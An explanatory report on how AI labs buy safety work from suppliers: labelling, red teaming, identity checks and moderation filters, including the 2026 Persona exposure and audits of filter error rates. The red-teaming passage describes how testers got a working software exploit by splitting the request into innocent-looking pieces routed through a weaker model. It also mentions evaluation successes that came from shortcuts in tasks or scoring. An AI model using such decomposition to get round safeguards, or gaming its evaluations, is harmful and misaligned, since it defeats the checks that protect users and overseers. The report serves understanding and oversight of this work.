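# Outsourced components in AI safety work and the trust they require

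## What safety work do AI labs buy from outside, and what must they trust?

AI labs are companies that develop large AI models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, and Google and Meta have their own. A lab has to stop people from using its models to do serious harm, and to find out before release whether a model behaves badly on its own. This work starts during training and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A lab's safety stack is the set of components it uses for this work, including training labels, pre-release tests, user checks and content filters.

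AI labs rely on outside suppliers for some of their safety work, including staffing firms, identity-checking companies, security startups, research groups and government institutes. A supplier may see a user's passport, a private conversation or an unreleased model. The lab often cannot check the supplier's work without redoing it.

### One model, from training to use

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a good example because Anthropic published a lot about how it tested the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards on biology and hacking, and is available only to vetted users.

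Labs first use outside suppliers for data labelling, the paid human work of writing, ranking or marking examples that train or test a model. A common task is to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The lab then trains the model towards the kind of answer people pick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes engaging workers through outside platforms for this kind of preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The training data for the older Claude 4 also included material from labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

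One such supplier is Mercor, a startup that recruits specialists in fields like medicine, law and literature to produce training data. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A labelling supplier typically receives the lab's prompts and its instructions on what counts as a good answer, and the contractors may also get to talk to a live model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests that they can do so a great deal. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the missing filters had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. Each contractor decides little, but their combined judgements shape what the model learns to treat as a good or safe answer.

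Red teaming comes before release. It means attacking or stress-testing a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The target is often a pre-release model, one that the public cannot yet use, and testers often get it with some safeguards switched off. For Fable 5.1 the safeguards were themselves the target, and Anthropic contracted outside firms to attack them:

- Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It got no complete working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did end up with one, by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps.
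- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that anyone could turn into a weapon.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, also ran an automated attacker against the model. The attacker got useful information from the model on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

Other outside testers measure what a model can do, regardless of whether its safeguards work. METR, a research group that studies how much AI models can do on their own, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an Anthropic employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not tried to verify Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in the company's own policies. Anthropic considers findings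 like these when it rates risks and decides whether to launch a model, but the decision remains its own. Anthropic has also worked with government testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

OpenAI similarly gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those working on biology and hacking tried the model both with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning. One of OpenAI's testers for hacking ability is Irregular, a startup that also tests models for Meta and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular runs capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which the model must break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers sometimes lower the safeguards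 for these exercises to measure the model's underlying ability (OpenAI, 2026). Safety then depends heavily on the evaluation environment, meaning the computers and network in which the model runs during the test. This environment should have no unintended route to real systems, but Irregular's had one in 2026.

Once the model is public, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities. Persona, a San Francisco company, supplies the check. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Software turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares that with the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Persona collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, and Anthropic sets the rules on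 how Persona may use them and for how long. Anthropic's staff can look at the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but they do not copy them.

So the supplier checks whether the face and the document match, and the lab decides what a match unlocks. OpenAI divides these roles in a similar way. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a customer who passes may still need separate approval for a given model, and nobody can manually override a result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer asked for help after failing what the post calls the Persona check, having photographed an ID on a screen instead of the card itself. A single forum post is weak evidence, but if it is right, two rival labs have relied on the same company to verify their users' identities.

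The last stage is monitoring how people use the model. A moderation classifier is a model that scores text, images or audio for harmful content so that the lab can block or review it. It can flag harmless content (a false positive) or miss harmful content (a false negative). Anthropic uses its own filter to guard Fable 5.1 against hacking requests. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on the outputs of both. If it is blocked, an older Claude model answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepts that the filter will block some legitimate work.

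OpenAI also uses outside firms for human review. Its *Sub-processor list* names the outsourcing companies TaskUs and Accenture as content moderators and Cinder Technologies as the provider of the platform. OpenAI may send these suppliers samples of content that its own models flag, and the platform keeps the samples only during the review. The reviewers advise OpenAI, which handles enforcement itself. The labs also make smaller purchases. OpenAI lets web-hosting suppliers run safety classifiers on pages that people create with ChatGPT, and share the results. Anthropic uses Sift and Arkose Labs to detect fraud and abuse, according to StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a tracker's copy of Anthropic's own list.

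### What the large labs build themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models, build their own main classifiers and make their own release decisions. Anthropic also ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

Some safety work is hard to outsource because few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure to do it. To find out how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, might become if someone retrained it to do harm, OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI reports that the reviewers' comments changed the procedure. For safety work, these labs mostly buy people's time, document checks and second opinions.

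### Why they buy the rest

The most obvious reason labs buy safety work from outside is scale. Millions of conversations with paid contractors require a workforce that a research company is unlikely to keep on its own payroll. Buying from a supplier can also be faster, because the supplier often has its tools ready before a lab hires it. Gray Swan, for example, had already trained its automated attacker on techniques from its public hacking competitions.

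Labs also go outside for expertise that few people have. To judge how well Mythos 5.1 could design biological sequences, Anthropic used a challenge from the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics. Dyno had given it to 57 people since 2018, all from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. A lab starting from nothing could not assemble a comparison group like that in the weeks before a launch. Anthropic also went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and several partners for its virology tests.

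Legal obligations are also a factor. Anthropic cites them as one reason it checks identities, and it engages outside evaluators under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A lab could hire its own virologists and reviewers, and could eventually write its own identity checker, but it has to go outside for independent review. OpenAI says outside assessors protect a lab against blind spots and against confirming what it already believes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic likewise aims to have credible outsiders review its risk reports. How independent such reviews are is debatable. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish, although OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results.

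### Secrecy, correctness, continuity, candour

A lab that hands over any of this work has to trust the supplier for four things.

Secrecy means that the supplier keeps what it receives away from anyone who should not have it, including users' documents and chats and the lab's own instructions and unreleased models. Contracts help. For example, the excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements with testers treat even the testers' own work as confidential. But a contract does not prevent theft, so the amount of material a supplier holds also matters. Under the principle that security engineers call least privilege, a supplier gets only the data and access its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A fair example is that OpenAI gives its moderators samples of flagged content rather than the whole stream.

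Correctness means that the work is right, and work can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's tests of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The tests at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once those were excluded. A less careful tester would have reported the higher figure in good faith.

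Continuity means that the supplier is still operating, and still doing the job properly, when the lab needs it. Suppliers can fail, sell themselves to a competitor or suffer an outage. They can also stop for good reasons, as Irregular did when it paused its evaluations after the 2026 incidents. The damage depends on what the supplier does. Losing a labelling firm for a week delays a training project, while losing an identity checker keeps new users out of the features it guards.

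Candour means that the supplier reports bad news fully and promptly, including news that makes the supplier look bad. It is separate from correctness, since a tester can run a flawless test and soften the write-up, and a firm can label data accurately while hiding a break-in. Candour is probably the hardest of the four to check, because a lab that hears nothing can't tell whether the supplier has nothing to report or is hiding something.

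Every supplier needs some of each. The table gives the kind of trust that matters most.

| Supplier's work | Examples | Trust it chiefly needs | Harm if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Mercor | Correctness | The model learns from bad examples, and tests built on them mislead |
| Red teaming and capability tests | METR, Gray Swan, Irregular | Candour | The lab releases a dangerous model on the strength of a reassuring report |
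| Identity verification | Persona | Secrecy | Thieves get passports and face scans, which people cannot easily replace |
| Automated abuse detection | Sift, Arkose Labs | Continuity | The lab must run unprotected or shut users out |
| Human review of flagged content | TaskUs, Accenture | Correctness | Harmful use continues, or innocent users lose their accounts |

### Fourth parties

A fourth party is a supplier's own supplier, with which the lab has no contract. For example, a lab such as Anthropic buys training data from Mercor, and Mercor uses LiteLLM, free and widely used software that connects applications to AI services. Anthropic can question Mercor, write security terms into its contract, and leave if it does not like the answers. Being Mercor's customer gives it no such power over LiteLLM's developers, and it may not even know that Mercor uses their software.

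That chain is vulnerable to software supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with shared software and so compromises everyone who installs it. Attackers did this to LiteLLM in 2026, and Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

A lab can at least ask its suppliers which other companies they rely on. Persona, for example, publishes a list of the companies that may process its customers' personal data and marks each as either required or conditional on the services a customer chooses. A lab that buys fewer services can therefore keep its users' data from some of these companies, but not from the required ones.

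## What are the risks of checking users' identity through another company?

A lab that buys identity checks sends images of its users' passports and faces to a company the users did not choose. That company may lose the images, keep them too long, or wrongly reject an honest user.

### Why labs check identity

Some checks are about age. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that the law in some places requires users to prove their age before they can keep using ChatGPT. Elsewhere, according to *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is and when the user is active. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access with a selfie. Anthropic admits only adults and gets some of its age information from app stores. Its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that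 laws in certain US states now require the stores to verify ages and share the result with developers.

Other checks control who gets stronger models. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that build on its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* quotes the company as saying it did so because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer suspects that the company also wanted to stop rivals from distilling its models (training new models on their outputs). The developer gives no direct evidence, though OpenAI had publicly complained that the Chinese lab DeepSeek might have distilled its models.

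The strictest checks apply to capabilities that could do serious damage. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers abilities that ordinary accounts do not get. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must pass a government ID check through Persona, along with further checks of their identity and of signals such as device health. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that these abilities should be widely available to defenders, but that access should grow with trust. Anthropic likewise reserves Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users.

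Anthropic also uses identity checks to settle disputes. Its privacy policy has covered these checks since July 2026, but only for consumer accounts (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). A spokesperson said the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic's help page also mentions routine checks.

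### One check, from photograph to storage

The details vary by lab and purpose, but a full check goes roughly like this:

1. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or similar card. Software reads the name and date of birth and looks for signs of tampering. Both labs insist on the physical card and refuse scans and screenshots, presumably because a copy makes editing harder to spot.
2. The user takes a live selfie with a phone or webcam.
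3. A liveness test tries to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a replayed video or an AI-made face.
4. Software turns the selfie and the portrait on the card into templates, which are sets of numbers that describe each face, and calculates how similar they are. A score above some threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors, but it also refuses more genuine users whose photo is old or badly lit.
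5. The supplier may compare the user's details with lists of people under sanctions, or of politicians and others whose position exposes them to bribery. This step can also run on its own, without a document or a selfie.
6. The supplier sends the lab an answer, which may be a bare pass or fail, a date of birth, or access to the whole record.
7. The supplier deletes the images or stores them.

L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that Persona's software can check whether a selfie repeats an earlier pose or has a background similar to another user's. These checks could catch a fraudster who produces selfies of fifty different faces in one room. They also suggest that Persona has to keep some data from earlier selfies for comparison.

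### Who keeps what, and for how long

OpenAI's clearest promise is about age checks. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. In an undated help page, *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?*, OpenAI describes another route through the payments company Stripe and promises immediate deletion.

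OpenAI says less about its checks on organisations, and its instructions for them name no supplier and give no retention period. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, said in February 2026 that OpenAI's policy is to keep data for one year and that Persona lets no customer keep it for more than three. He said this in emails that vmfunc (2026) published in *the watchers, pt. 2*.

Anthropic sets the retention period for its own checks but has not told users what it is. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's policy, which covers the document image, ID number, date of birth, photos or video of the user and face templates. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports no specific period for the documents, selfies or templates, only a promise to keep personal data as long as reasonably necessary.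 The only published limit is therefore Persona's three years. Anthropic names only Persona but refers to its "fraud prevention partners" in the plural, so other companies may handle some of this data.

Anthropic uses a different supplier, Yoti, for age checks, according to SQ Magazine. Yoti deletes the user's personal information after the check and returns only "over", "under" or an age in years, according to Yoti's *Data Privacy*.

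| Check | Supplier | What the lab gets | How long the supplier keeps the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, age | Persona | Date of birth or age prediction | Up to 7 days |
| OpenAI, organisations | Persona, according to customers | At least a pass or fail | 1 year, according to Song |
| Anthropic, identity | Persona | Staff can view the record on Persona's platform | No published period; Persona's limit is 3 years |
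| Anthropic, age | Yoti | "Over", "under" or an age | Deleted after the check |

The lab may also be able to retrieve documents stored on the supplier's computers. The forum post points out that Persona's technical documentation describes a way for customers to retrieve a government ID record automatically. The post also says that Persona presumably keeps IDs forever, which conflicts with Song's three-year limit. But the Persona clause it quotes on face scans counts the three years from the user's last interaction with Persona. Read literally, that could extend the period for someone who uses Persona again on another site.

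### The Persona exposure of February 2026

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers reported that they had found 2,456 of Persona's files open to anyone on the internet. One of them, known as Celeste or vmfunc, had been looking for a way around the age checks on Discord, a chat platform that had been trying out Persona.

The files were source maps, which turn a website's compressed code back into readable code. They covered only Persona's front end, the part that runs in a visitor's browser. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had left the maps switched on while testing a new server arrangement. The test address had existed for twelve days. Persona's security team heard about the researchers' post more than two and a half hours after it was published, and shut the address down 24 minutes later.

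Because the code was readable, the researchers could list what Persona's platform can do. They counted 269 kinds of check, including searches for "adverse media" in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. They also drew conclusions from the names of web addresses, but those conclusions were much less certain. Persona's answers in the table come from Song's emails and from Harris.

| Claim | What it rested on | Persona's answer |
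|---|---|---|
| The platform can compare a selfie with photos of politicians and people on watchlists | The code | True, if the customer opts in, the user consents, and other details already match |
| The platform can file reports of suspicious activity with US and Canadian agencies | The code | True for financial institutions, which use their own credentials |
| OpenAI has had its own watchlist service since November 2023 | Public records of web certificates | True. It compares name, birthdate and country with public sanctions lists, and stores nothing |
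| OpenAI has built a watchlist of all its users | Inference from the address "openai-watchlistdb" | False |
| Persona has a link to Fivecast ONYX, a surveillance tool that the US immigration agency ICE bought | Inference from the address "onyx" | False. An engineer named it after a Pokémon |

Harris says that the domain never held customer data or had a federal customer. The researchers found leaked code but did not report finding anyone's records. They also said that the files contained no reference to Fivecast or ICE. The inference still led some readers to threaten Persona employees, including interns, whose names the researchers had taken from comments in the code and published. vmfunc later removed the names.

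It is harder to establish what Persona does for OpenAI. The front end contains every feature customers can buy, so a feature's presence there is weak evidence that OpenAI uses it. Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). Song also wrote that Persona passes nothing it processes for OpenAI to the American or Canadian financial-crime agencies. ChatGPT users probably care about this claim most, but vmfunc lists it as unverified because nobody outside the two companies can inspect the system. The claim still carries some weight, because Song put it in writing knowing that vmfunc would publish it.

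The best-supported finding about OpenAI concerns the watchlist service. vmfunc complains that the service had been running for about 18 months before OpenAI disclosed any identity requirement to users. Biometric Update did mention sanctions screening through Persona when OpenAI began verifying organisations, so the service was not entirely secret. But a trade publication is a poor way for users to learn that a supplier is comparing their names with a sanctions list.

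By vmfunc's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered three. Questions without a full answer include what makes the software label a face "suspicious" and whether police can get the data of people who fail a check. Harris admits that Persona had no clear rule about source maps on test systems and no automatic scan for them. Persona, which holds passports, learned from a blog post that one of its public servers was misconfigured. For a lab, this is more worrying than how the exposure looked to outsiders, which takes up much of the review.

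According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Discord and Persona both said that their trial had lasted less than a month and ended before the researchers found the files. Discord added that only a small number of users had taken part. Discord's statements about the data were inconsistent. It had assured users that face scans never leave their device and that its suppliers delete documents quickly, in most cases immediately, but on a help page it later deleted, it told UK users that Persona might store what they submitted for up to seven days.

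### The Discord breach

Discord's users had good reason to doubt such assurances. In October 2025 the company disclosed that attackers had breached 5CA, a supplier that handled customer support. Gioino reports that they accessed the government IDs of more than 70,000 people. According to Discord, the breach affected only users who had contacted its support or trust and safety teams, and it also exposed some of these users' IP addresses and limited billing data. L33tz adds that the attackers demanded a ransom for the ID photos.

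According to Discord, the documents leaked from a help desk. A lab can easily overlook this weakness when it negotiates with an identity checker. Even if the checker deletes every image within a week, a user whose check went wrong may have sent the same passport to customer support. Appeals and complaints create extra copies, often at a company that was not chosen for its ability to protect identity documents.

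Anthropic avoids one of these copies because its staff review appeals on Persona's platform and do not download the images. But users can still create a copy by attaching a photo of their passport to the help form.

### How retention changes the size of a theft

Suppose a supplier has carried out 2,000 checks a day for a lab for years. The number of records it holds is 2,000 multiplied by the number of days it keeps each one.

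| Retention | Records available to a thief |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 14,000 |
| 30 days | 60,000 |
| 1 year | 730,000 |
| 3 years | 2,190,000 |

The figures are invented, but the periods are realistic. Shortening the period from three years to 30 days cuts the loss by about 97%, even though the supplier's computers are just as easy to break into.

Short retention protects less against an intruder who stays in the system. With seven-day retention and 2,000 new records a day, an intruder who goes unnoticed for 60 days gets the 14,000 records already there plus 120,000 new ones, or 134,000 people's records. So a lab should also care about how quickly its supplier notices a break-in, and it is not encouraging that Persona had a test server open for twelve days.

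### Wrongful refusals, forgeries and AI-made faces

Persona has disclosed only one error rate. Song told vmfunc that more than 99% of hits on watchlists and lists of politicians are false. When the software flags a user, it has almost always matched them to a different person with similar details. If one in 100 users in the example above produced a hit, the supplier would flag 20 people a day and find a real match less than once every five days.

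The burden also falls unevenly. Song said that 20 entries on the lists cause more than 40% of the false hits, so people who share details with one of those entries may be wrongly flagged repeatedly. Persona can clear an innocent namesake automatically by comparing faces. Song argued that this can only help the people involved, but that seems too generous, because Persona has to process a person's face to correct a mistake about a name. According to Song, OpenAI does not use the face comparison for its list screening.

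Much less information is available about the other steps. vmfunc asked how often Persona's liveness test wrongly labels a real person as high risk, and had no answer by the time the emails came out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages both list common reasons for failure, such as blurred photos and expired cards, but not how often checks fail or how many forged documents or AI-made faces get through. This may be partly because the technology is new at this scale. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, notes that online services are deploying age checks widely for the first time.

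Labs handle refusals differently. OpenAI gives no further details about a decision on an organisation and allows no manual override, although the customer keeps any access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. If an app store has the wrong age for someone, Anthropic cannot correct it, and the user has to contact the store.

Determined abusers may not need a forgery. The forum post suggests that they could pay other people to take the check, or steal accounts that have already passed. OpenAI has since made accounts in its cyber programme harder to steal by requiring members to use a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. A passkey doesn't stop abusers from paying someone to take the check with a genuine passport.

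Evidence from social media supports this. Australia's regulator said platforms had shut about 4.7 million accounts held by under-16s in the first weeks of a national ban. Malwarebytes, citing interviews by Euronews, says many children were still getting in through simple workarounds. Both reports can be true, because a check can stop many people and still fail against anyone who makes an effort.

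### Is the check worth the risk?

The best argument for verification is that it lets a lab with a model that is good at finding software flaws give defenders the stronger version first. Otherwise, the lab can only offer that ability to everyone or to nobody. Verification also makes bans harder to escape, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. And a user whose account looks suspicious can prove who they are instead of losing the account.

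Privacy advocates reply that the burden falls mostly on honest users. EFF, an American digital-rights group, says matching a face to an ID is usually the most sensitive way to check age, because the ID contains so much other information. It adds that some suppliers, such as Incode, do not delete the data automatically. Someone whose face data is stolen cannot replace their face as they could a passport. Celeste told L33tz that people with bad intentions will be able to get around these checks, while ordinary people will not.

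Whether an ID check is justified depends largely on what the lab is protecting. A programme for vetted security researchers has relatively few members, each of whom gains something valuable and potentially dangerous. An ID check there is easy to defend, even if some impostors get through, because it makes misuse harder and creates few records. The case for mass age checks is much weaker because they involve far more people, most of whom want nothing dangerous, and the lab only needs to know whether each person is old enough.

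### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

A lab can learn much less about a user from an age check than from an identity check. Yoti, for example, can report only whether the user is "over" or "under" a given age. OpenAI's age check reveals somewhat more, since OpenAI may receive a full date of birth. Yoti also offers age tokens, small files in the user's browser that record the result of a check and how and when it took place, but no personal information. The user can show the token to another site that accepts it instead of handing over a document again.

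These designs protect the user from the lab, but the supplier still sees the face or the card. Estimating the user's age on their own phone can avoid that, because the image never leaves the phone. Discord promised this for its face scans, and Song says that Persona offers it too. But the lab then has to trust software running on a device that the user controls.

Sites can instead check users' ages with cryptography. A public authority, such as a passport office, puts a digitally signed credential containing a person's date of birth on their phone. When a site asks whether the person is an adult, the phone keeps the credential and sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement here is that the phone holds a credential with a valid signature and that *b* ≤ *t* − 18 years, where *b* is the date of birth and *t* is today's date. The site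 learns that the inequality holds, but not *b* or the person's name. If the phone makes a fresh proof each time, two sites cannot tell from the proofs that they have the same visitor.

No identity supplier needs to collect passport images in this scheme, so there is no store of them to steal. The authority that issues the credential still has to get the date right and keep its signing key safe. The proof does not show who is holding the phone, so a teenager could use a parent's. Adding a selfie would fix that, but would require collecting some of the data that the scheme avoids. Neither OpenAI's identity check nor Anthropic's currently accepts digital IDs or mobile driving licences, the most obvious places to put such a credential.

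Some purposes also require more than a yes or no. A similar proof could give each person a code that stays the same at one lab and differs everywhere else, so the lab could ban the code without knowing the person's name. But a lab deciding whether to help someone with hacking or biology wants to know who they are, where they work and whether their reasons make sense, so it probably still needs a real name and someone to check it.

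## How far can a moderation filter built by someone else be relied on?

Labs and app developers use moderation filters to handle what people type and upload. A filter combines a classifier, which scores content, with a rule that turns the score into an action. A lab or developer that gets the classifier from a supplier also accepts the supplier's definition of harm and the classifier's error rates. Both can change when the supplier updates the classifier, and the supplier can also close the service.

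### From a score to a decision

OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation endpoint. A developer sends it a text or an image and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means higher confidence that the content belongs in that category. The response also includes a yes-or-no result for whether the content is potentially harmful. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic decisions to block content.

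Developers can also set a threshold, the score at which their app acts. Suppose a message scores 0.6 for harassment. A children's game with a threshold of 0.4 would block it, while a political forum with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. As with face matching, lowering the threshold catches more harassment but also blocks more harmless messages, and raising it does the reverse.

Developers get little help in choosing a score threshold. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Another complains that OpenAI does not return the cut-off it uses to flag content. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes a tool that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if its highest score passes the developer's threshold. The developer's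 threshold can therefore make the filter stricter than OpenAI's verdict, but not more lenient.

The chance that a comment scored 0.9 is harmful depends on how common harmful comments are on the platform, and it can be far below 90%. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 0.9 meant a 90% chance of harm on such a mix, so that harmful comments with that score outnumbered harmless ones by nine to one. Real platforms contain far less harm, and Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the odds that a comment scored 0.9 is harmful are 9 × 0.0029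 / 0.9971, or about 0.026, which is a chance of roughly 2.6%.

Sometimes the words alone do not show whether a message is harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send this to a 13-year-old they are grooming, or an older sibling might send it about a surprise present. A classifier that reads one message at a time has to give both the same score.

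### Hosted services, downloadable models and lists of known images

Hosted services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety run on the supplier's computers. The buyer needs no hardware and gets improvements automatically, but has to send users' content to another company and accept whatever model that company is running that day.

A buyer can instead download a model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and run it privately. Users' messages then stay with the buyer, and the model changes only when the buyer replaces it. But the buyer has to pay for the computing and notice when the model is out of date.

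Downloadable moderation models differ in who defines harm. Meta trained Llama Guard on fixed lists of categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Llama Guard was also tested only within those lists, so the tests do not show how well it would follow someone else's rules. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the organization using the model writes the rules and supplies them along with the content.

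Platforms usually look for images of child sexual abuse with a different method, called hash matching. A specialist body first confirms that an image shows abuse. Software then turns the image into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and adds the hash to a list. A platform computes the hash of each upload and looks for a match. Because someone has already checked the original, a match is much stronger evidence than a high score from a classifier. But hash matching finds only images already on the list, so platforms also run classifiers to look for new ones.

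### Who depends on whom

Anthropic and OpenAI build their own main classifiers, and OpenAI also supplies ordinary moderation to others. An app developer can now ask for moderation scores in the same request that generates a reply. The model still writes the reply, and the developer has to check the scores before showing it to anyone. If the moderation step fails, the response may contain an error where the scores should be. An app that doesn't check for this error would show users unfiltered text.

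To detect child-abuse material, the labs themselves use tools and data from outside organizations. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the company compares uploads with hashes from its own child safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn, an American nonprofit. It also uses Thorn's classifier to look for images that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs other developers to largely the same sources, including hash lists from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, and the IWF, a British charity.

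Labs have a good reason to depend on specialists to detect images of child sexual abuse. Merely possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a lab cannot collect thousands of them to train a classifier as it would with insults. OpenAI offers a separate classifier for such images, but only to organisations it has approved.

Many companies rely on a few specialists. Thorn's *2025 Impact* reports that 86 technology companies used its detection products that year and processed 415.3 billion files. A mistake at Thorn could affect dozens of platforms at once. Thorn can also stop serving a platform. According to Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*, Thorn told NBC News in 2025 that it had ended its contract with X, formerly Twitter, and that X had stopped paying recent invoices.

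### What independent tests have found

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services with more than five million queries. It used existing sets of texts labelled by people, with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The table compares results on Civil Comments, which contains mostly open abuse, and SBIC, a collection of stereotypes and veiled hate.

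| Service | Open abuse: harmless texts flagged | Open abuse: hateful texts missed | Veiled hate: harmless texts flagged | Veiled hate: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
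| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a far larger share of the veiled hate than of the open abuse. Google's service caught nearly all the open abuse, but only by flagging more than half of the harmless comments. Perspective probably had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw produced the labels for it. The tests date from March to August 2024, and OpenAI released a new moderation model that September, so the OpenAI row describes an older product.

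Some of these errors come from the threshold. On a third dataset, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts, but it scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. A buyer who accepts the default may therefore get a much worse filter than the classifier could provide.

Results vary even more between languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts caught). Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5 in Singlish and less than 1 in both Chinese and Tamil. OpenAI's service averaged 51 across the four languages,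 Azure AI Content Safety 66 and Qwen3Guard 82. OpenAI states in *omni moderation information for developers* that its 2024 model was more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, which may well be true, but a buyer in Singapore still needs to know how accurate the model is in Tamil.

The ranking is not entirely fair because about a fifth of the texts came from an automated attack on five filters, and the researchers kept the attempts that fooled them. The five included filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not Qwen3Guard.

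The F1 scores are also inflated because about 77% of the texts were harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 87, which is higher than the average F1 of any of the 13 filters. A buyer whose users are mostly harmless learns very little from F1 on a test like this and should ask for the false-positive rate.

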